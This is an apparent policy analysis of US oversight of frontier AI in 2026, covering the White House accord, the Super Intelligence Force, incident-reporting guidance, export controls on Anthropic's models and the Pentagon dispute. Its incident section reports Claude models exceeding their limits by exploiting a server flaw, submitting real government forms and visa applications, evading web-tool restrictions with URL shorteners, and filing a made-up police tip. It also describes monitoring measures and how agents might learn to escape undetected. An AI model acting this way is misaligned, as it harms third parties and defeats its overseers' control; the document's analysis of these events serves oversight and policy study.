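OpenAI has been the institute's most visible supporter in the industry. In June 2026 it asked the government to give the institute more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the institute's testing skill. The company had also talked to officials about preserving the institute's power. OpenAI may prefer the institute's evaluators to security officials, who are less used to working with companies and more likely to delay a release.

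Other company leaders have put more emphasis on outside bodies. After the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory third-party testing. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent, industry-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

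David Sacks has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models. His warning applies to private auditors as much as to the institute or the NSA.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing has if companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. Government evaluators have classified knowledge and, unlike outside firms, don't need the developer's business. But $10 million a year pays for far fewer tests than the companies could fund.

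## The White House Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and incident reporting

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch with President Trump. In the one-page voluntary document, the companies promised to have outside evaluators check their safety controls. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force of senior officials. It soon told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models, although press accounts mention no legal basis for the demand.

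### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed alongside Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

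- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

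The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although both made the White House commitments of 2023. Both train large models of their own, so Zuckerberg's statement that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed themselves is true only if one excludes them. Microsoft lets the government's institute test its models, but Amazon has no publicly known testing agreement with the institute.

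Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order on government access to new models, and suggests that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". This slightly overstates the contrast, because the June framework remains in place and the accord covers things the framework doesn't, such as how a company controls its models during training.

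### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the report

The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company therefore presumably chooses and pays its own auditor and decides how much to show it. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the published wording doesn't require the company to send it to the government or release it to the public.

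Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their financial auditors. But federal law requires those audits, sets rules for the auditors' independence and makes companies publish the auditors' opinions. The accord has no equivalent safeguards. A board committee's independence is also limited. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

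An outside review can still be thorough if the company wants it to be. Shortly before the accord, Anthropic described an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic gave METR records from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Another company could probably satisfy the accord's wording with a week of access and a small set of documents.

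The accord also specifies no penalty. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the board committee is supposed to get them fixed. If the committee does nothing, the government may never find out. Stan reports that Trump has called the accord "morally binding", in effect admitting that it isn't legally binding. As with the 2023 commitments, the FTC could act only if a company deceived consumers about what it was doing.

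The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they did not say what conditions would call for doing so.

### The SI Force and its charter

Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, became director of national intelligence in August 2026. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The Force has three vice chairs:

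- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees the federal workforce.

Two of the vice chairs came from the technology industry. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and xAI. Their experience should help them understand the companies. But the White House does not seem to apply a consistent rule about industry ties, since it had removed Collin Burns from the institute that spring, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

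*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

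The open-meeting rules for advisory committees might apply because of Sacks and Rice. Under the 2005 ruling on Dick Cheney's energy task force, this probably depends on whether they have a vote or a veto. Press accounts of the charter don't include this detail, and neither the White House nor a court seems to have settled the question.

#### What the Force is supposed to do

According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump said only in his 4 October announcement that the Force would coordinate federal policy, deal with companies, consumers, religious organisations and other groups, and report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. He did not indicate what authority it would have.

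The charter, which the Force adopted on 15 October, gives it more specific tasks. The White House does not seem to have published the text, so this description relies on press reports. They describe a review of AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. The Force's report to Trump is also to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The report is due by 12 February 2027, 120 days after the charter's adoption.

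Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to report incidents. The Force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC, according to NDTV. PCAST is to write its risk report separately.

As of early October, nothing the White House had released gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. After the first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that officials had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That suggests some follow-up, but not necessarily penalties for companies that break their voluntary promises.

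There is little public evidence of progress since then. CNA has reported a meeting between administration officials and the accord's signatories. Clayton has replaced Cairncross as acting national cyber director, so he may now hold both leading roles in the accord working group. As of early December, the Force does not seem to have published its protocol for the accord, a list of the companies' auditors or the rules for reporting incidents.

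### The test model that applied for visas

The Force dealt with its first incident before it had a charter. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed unintended behaviour by its Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing restrictions on data. Other models used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic did not name.

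The State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. Nobody processed them because they were all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Sources disagree on the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the model submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) puts both batches in 2026. PJ Media's account is somewhat more convincing because it is attributed to a State Department official.

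One of Anthropic's examples may explain what happened. Anthropic gave a model a practice version of a government form to fill in. When the model couldn't use the practice version, it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not say which agency received the form, so this may be a different case.

In a separate test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description in the area". A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

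The Force responded on the day of Anthropic's report. It described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. Its leaders wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." "Fraudulent" is a strong word for these cases, because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. Anthropic said the model in the Philadelphia case appeared to be producing example content for its task.

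If PJ Media's dates are right, about fourteen months passed between the first visa applications and Anthropic's disclosure. But the White House says Anthropic found the incidents only in late September, which would mean the company reported them within about two weeks. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid triggering it by not searching its records. Anthropic found most of these cases through its own search, which it began in July and then widened from cybersecurity tests to other situations in which Claude could have reached the internet.

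### Would the visa applications count as a control incident?

On 16 October, a week after Anthropic's report, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the voluntary *Key Practices*, which give companies official definitions. National Law Review (2026) summarises three of them.

In an SI control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target.

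A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take the action. If a hidden message on a web page tricks an agent into sending someone money, the agencies treat the payment as instructed. That would be a serious security problem for the company, but not mainly a control incident.

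If the visa applications came about the way Anthropic's practice-form example suggests, Anthropic wanted the model to complete a practice form and the model submitted a real one. The submission would then be uninstructed, and it would also go beyond an implicit limit on the task. If a tester had instead accidentally given the model the real State Department address and told it to submit the form, the model would have followed a bad instruction.

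Whether the applications were "significant", as the definition requires, is harder to decide. Twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed did almost no damage. But the agencies list unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident, and an application to the State Department fits that description well, so the applications probably count. Even if they are considered too minor, they could be called a near-miss, because a model that filled in every field might have put false applications in front of consular staff.

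The applications would not count as a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, because the State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. A company that looked only for hacks could have decided it had nothing to report.

### The ten practices

The *Key Practices* are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. They follow the order in which a company would deal with an incident.

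| Stage | Practices | Examples of the agencies' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set up technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Give agents only the access they need; limit them to approved websites; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning and actions; plant decoys that raise an alarm when an agent escapes its limits |
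| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down the unwanted activity | Save the model's weights, logs and blocked actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Check containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell third parties whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target |

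The agencies advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the system monitoring it. They also recommend checking the facts of an incident with people and with models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share the weakness it is investigating.

For training specifically, the agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a company penalises a model each time a monitor catches it leaving its test environment, the model might learn to stay inside, but it might also learn to leave without setting off the monitor.

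A list of approved websites that left out the State Department's would probably have stopped the visa applications. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose a broader remedy and cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. The company plans to keep the restriction until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that never uses the real web during testing may behave differently when customers give it access.

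The institute's work on agent hijacking goes back to January 2025, which the legal analysis in National Law Review overlooks when it calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and users about the risks of AI agents. But the analysis makes a good case that the practices will matter in court. Judges, insurers and business customers may use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care, even though the agencies say the document is not legal guidance.

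This could also make companies less candid. The analysis advises them to consider running investigations under their lawyers' direction, so they can keep the resulting reports out of a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may give the government a less useful account of the incident.

### The reporting system Emil Michael is to build

Planning for AI incidents began before the break-ins of 2026. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to add AI to its existing incident response procedures, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) noted in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May. NIST's slides from the same workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Companies, researchers, governments and civil society share information on a continuing basis so that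 everyone can learn. An incident report formally notifies a designated government body of a particular event.

Michael's system is supposed to handle the formal notices. The White House wants "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The administration does not seem to have said which incidents qualify, how quickly companies must report them or who may use the reports.

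The list of incidents only partly matches the *Key Practices*. A jailbreak is not by itself a control incident, because a jailbroken model does what a person told it to do. The visa applications involved neither a jailbreak nor a hack, and would fall under "other issues". If Michael also adopts the agencies' definition, companies will know that they should report such cases.

He will also need a threshold for reporting. People constantly try to jailbreak popular models, and if companies report every success, officials could miss the few that matter. A useful rule might cover only methods that work repeatedly and get a model to give seriously dangerous help.

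Who receives the reports will affect what companies disclose. The *Key Practices* ask companies to make any legally required reports first, then voluntarily share further details with the institute and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Neither body can fine a developer. But one of the Force's vice chairs is Ferguson, whose agency can take companies to court, and the Force's planned law enforcement committee could presumably ask for the reports. Developers may therefore hesitate to volunteer a near-miss that nobody else has noticed.

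American aviation has a partial solution to this problem. Pilots and other aviation workers send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the information. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish people, except for crimes and accidents. The Force could treat near-misses in a similar way and leave serious incidents to the enforcement agencies. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder in AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the details of an incident might identify the company.

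### Are voluntary promises enough?

Officials defend the current approach mainly by citing speed and competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). In an interview that MeriTalk summarises, Kupor similarly said that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would continue, because there is no "magical kill switch".

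This is a better argument against making companies wait for permission to release a model than against making them report incidents. Telling the State Department about 20 visa forms takes a few hours and doesn't delay a release. Reports could help American companies compete if the others avoided the same failure because of one developer's warning.

Officials have a stronger point about speed. The companies could start work on the accord as soon as they signed it, whereas Congress has debated bills on the institute since 2024 without passing one. The October 2026 practices also reached developers within months of the incidents that made them urgent. A law written that month might have locked in definitions before anyone knew whether they worked.

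But officials can easily abandon an arrangement that they can set up quickly. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Another Democrat, Representative Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's concern is reasonable because Biden's order on AI did not survive the change of president.

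#### Existing liability law

Kupor also pointed to existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility. Liability can be a powerful incentive, since a company that expects to pay for the harm its agents cause will spend more on preventing it. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict every kind of failure.

Yet liability works poorly for the incidents the Force has dealt with so far. A plaintiff usually has to show an injury and trace it to the company. The visa applications injured nobody, and without Anthropic's disclosure the State Department might never have connected them to an AI test. Near-misses create no right to damages, even though they may be the best warning of a later disaster. Reporting rules would make liability work better, because victims cannot sue over incidents they don't know about.

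Kupor described a system that would not rely on lawsuits alone. Outside auditors would report to company boards, and officials could verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said officials would not simply take companies' word that they had tested their models properly. The accord provides for outside auditors who report to boards, but it gives officials no right to inspect anything. To inspect, they would need the company's consent or an existing power that applies.

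#### Penalties and standards

The Force insists that reporting is "not optional," which seems inconsistent with its own charter. According to press reports, the charter includes the question of whether the law should require companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. If a general duty already existed, officials wouldn't need to consider creating one. Even PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, noted that the Force had set an expectation without saying what penalties companies would face.

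Companies may still obey, because the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed developers that the administration can hurt them without a dedicated AI law. However, this threat gives them little guidance about what to report. They also cannot tell whether officials would treat a late report from a favoured company the same as one from a company they dislike.

California law offers one model for a clearer reporting duty. Since January 2026, the state has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would almost certainly not cover the visa applications. A federal rule could set a lower threshold for incidents involving government systems.

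The *Key Practices* offer a fairly detailed, voluntary public standard for handling incidents, so the critics' complaint that no public standard exists is now only partly true. The audits under the accord have no equivalent. One auditor could spend weeks attacking a company's controls while another mainly interviewed staff at a different company, and both companies could claim to have passed an independent assessment. The signatories might agree on a minimum when they meet to set standards, but they would be setting it for themselves.

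In February, the Force could recommend a legal duty to report incidents. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so the recommendation would conflict with his position. The companies would not necessarily oppose it, since OpenAI and Amodei have both asked for mandatory rules of some kind.

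## Powers the government can use against an unwilling company

The Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional" but named no penalty. Other parts of the government can impose penalties under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In the first half of 2026, the administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, excluded the company from military work and restricted foreign access to its two newest models. By autumn, the FTC was investigating the whole industry.

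### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president steer industry towards military needs. The president can put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and demand information about what it makes.

Biden used the power to demand information. Under Executive Order 14110, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights, and its red-teaming results. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

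No publicly known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in a real training run. One chip would take about 2.9 million days to reach 10^26 operations. A company with 30,000 of them would need a little over three months, so the duty applied only to companies with a lot of money and hardware.

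In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department never issued a final version. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, about six months before Grok 4 came out, so the reporting duty ended around the time companies began releasing the models it was meant to cover.

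No court ruled on the duty. A challenger could have argued that safety tests of a commercial chatbot have little to do with defence production. The Act's power to demand information is broadly worded, but since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The maximum penalty for refusing is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which would be a greater threat to executives than to their companies.

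Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a much more aggressive use of the Act in February 2026. He wanted Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude, but the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

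Hegseth never carried out the second threat. The Act could probably have required Anthropic to fill the Pentagon's orders for the Claude it already sold before other customers' orders. It is much less clear whether the Act could make a company retrain a model or offer terms it gives no other customer. The Commerce Department's rules let suppliers reject a priority order for something they don't supply.

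### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could threaten national security. The department usually does this through published lists, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

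Anthropic received one at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos has fewer and was for selected partners.

The department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. This applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too, although the regulations exempt permanent residents. The department did not order a worldwide shutdown, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Deliberate violations of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why the company acted within hours.

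#### Two accounts of the reason

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both sides agree that a report of a jailbreak prompted the letter. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, identified the source of the report as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

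*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts two accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more evidence. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic also says the institute tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

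All of this comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the institute. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require. I find Anthropic's account of the jailbreak more convincing, though in its 12 June statement the company did not answer the charge that it had refused to act.

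#### Why the department lifted the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Besides the technical fix, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing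 power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Lutnick has not said whether he would have lifted the order for the new classifier alone.

#### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. The department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

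It is hard to argue that giving users access to Fable is a "release" of technology, because they get answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code. The bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

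The department could reply that someone with enough access can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. It could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This second argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on every use of the model. The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but most Fable users never had access to them.

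A court might have settled this in a lawsuit that a customer, Legion LegalTech, filed on 23 June to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion LegalTech dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Future challengers will have difficulty because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. They would have to argue that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

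### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government that buys software can normally switch suppliers. Anthropic accepted this and offered to help the Pentagon switch. The litigation is about the further steps the administration took.

On 27 February 2026, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork followed in early March and relied mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who is now responsible for building the SI Force's incident reporting system. Michael treated Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as evidence of risk, which companies may consider when deciding how much to report through that system.

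Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
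| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No; the cause was the contract dispute |
| Was Anthropic entitled to a hearing first? | Yes | No; a later one was enough |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found little support for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access Claude once the military has installed it. The Pentagon had also given the company a top secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "we are very close here."

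The Washington court reached the opposite result mainly because the statute it applied is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

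The courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety, and acted only after the company refused its contract terms. That refusal is a good explanation for removing Claude from military systems, but it does not explain well why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from buying Claude for their own unrelated work, or why he announced the ban with an attack on Anthropic's "arrogance". Lin's finding of retaliation seems strongest for those wider measures.

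The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

If the ruling stands, officials will have a lot of discretion over other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company could also count as a risk if it can cut off customers for not paying, because it can deny the government access. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

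An exclusion cannot stop a company from selling to the public, but it can seriously damage its business. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. The Washington court was less worried, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A small developer that depended on defence work might not survive the same measures.

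### Prosecutors and the FTC

In section 4 of his June order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud (Federal Register). The section covers people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully, but it doesn't create a new offence.

Those laws are better suited to prosecuting criminals than developers, because the main computer crime statute generally requires someone to access a system intentionally. A company whose agent escapes from a test and breaks into a system usually didn't intend the break-in, even if the company was careless. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if managers knew that an agent was attacking real systems and let it continue.

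The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. According to National Law Review, it will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and act as the department's contact with the SI Force. It also takes over the work of the earlier task force against state AI laws, so it will enforce federal law against AI companies and also help oppose state laws that regulate them.

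The task force has no new powers, but it will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures, which could give companies a reason to follow standards that are officially voluntary. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't seem to require the task force's approval, but notification could slow cases and give companies' lawyers another set of officials to persuade.

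An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents and testimony in an investigation, but it needs a court order if a company refuses. To win a case, it must show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

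The FTC would struggle to act under either standard against a dangerous model that its developer described honestly, at least until the model hurt someone. When the FTC wins or settles a case, the remedy can be severe. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models that the company had built with users' photos. As of early December 2026, the agency does not seem to have announced charges from the current inquiry.

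### How voluntary are the voluntary arrangements?

Cooperation is voluntary only if a company can decline without officials punishing it by other means. Kessler came close to saying that companies can't. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order, which is the supposedly voluntary framework for the classified cyber test.

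Companies' behaviour partly supports the claim. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's promises about future models are stronger evidence, because Lutnick cited its agreement in the letter that lifted the controls.

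But the claim does not hold for every arrangement. The institute's five testing agreements all predate the June letter, and Meta apparently still has not signed one. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms when Hegseth threatened it with exclusion and use of the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic probably responded differently in the two cases because the export order did more harm to its business. Losing the Pentagon meant losing one large customer and some of its contractors, while the export order took the company's best products away from everyone overnight. Export controls therefore put the most pressure on developers to follow the voluntary cyber framework, even though officials have used these controls against only one developer.

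Courts offer some protection against informal pressure. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten a company's business partners to suppress speech. Lin relied on that ruling when she rejected the Pentagon's argument that a contract dispute involves no speech. But a developer that agrees to delay a model may struggle to show that officials suppressed its speech. It would also have to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have sued over the June restrictions.

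### The argument over discretion

Supporters of broad discretion can argue that the government sometimes needs to act quickly. If the jailbreak had let anyone use Fable to attack hospitals, a public rulemaking lasting months would have been too slow. Congress also cannot list every danger in advance, and officials may have secret evidence they can't put in a public notice. Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

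The argument is even stronger when the government is the customer. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The Washington court had similar concerns in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

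The export order shows the problem with using a power designed for another field. Sacks said the danger was that people could jailbreak Fable. An American criminal could have done that as easily as a foreign one, but the order applied only to foreigners. It protected against American misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that verified nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept selling the model to millions of Americans. The order also barred some of the foreign engineers who might have helped fix the problem.

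A poor fit also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting in court. This doesn't prove that the department acted out of spite. Lutnick lifted the order fairly quickly, and part of the government was working with Anthropic on Mythos throughout the spring. But the department published no standard that outsiders could use to check its decision.

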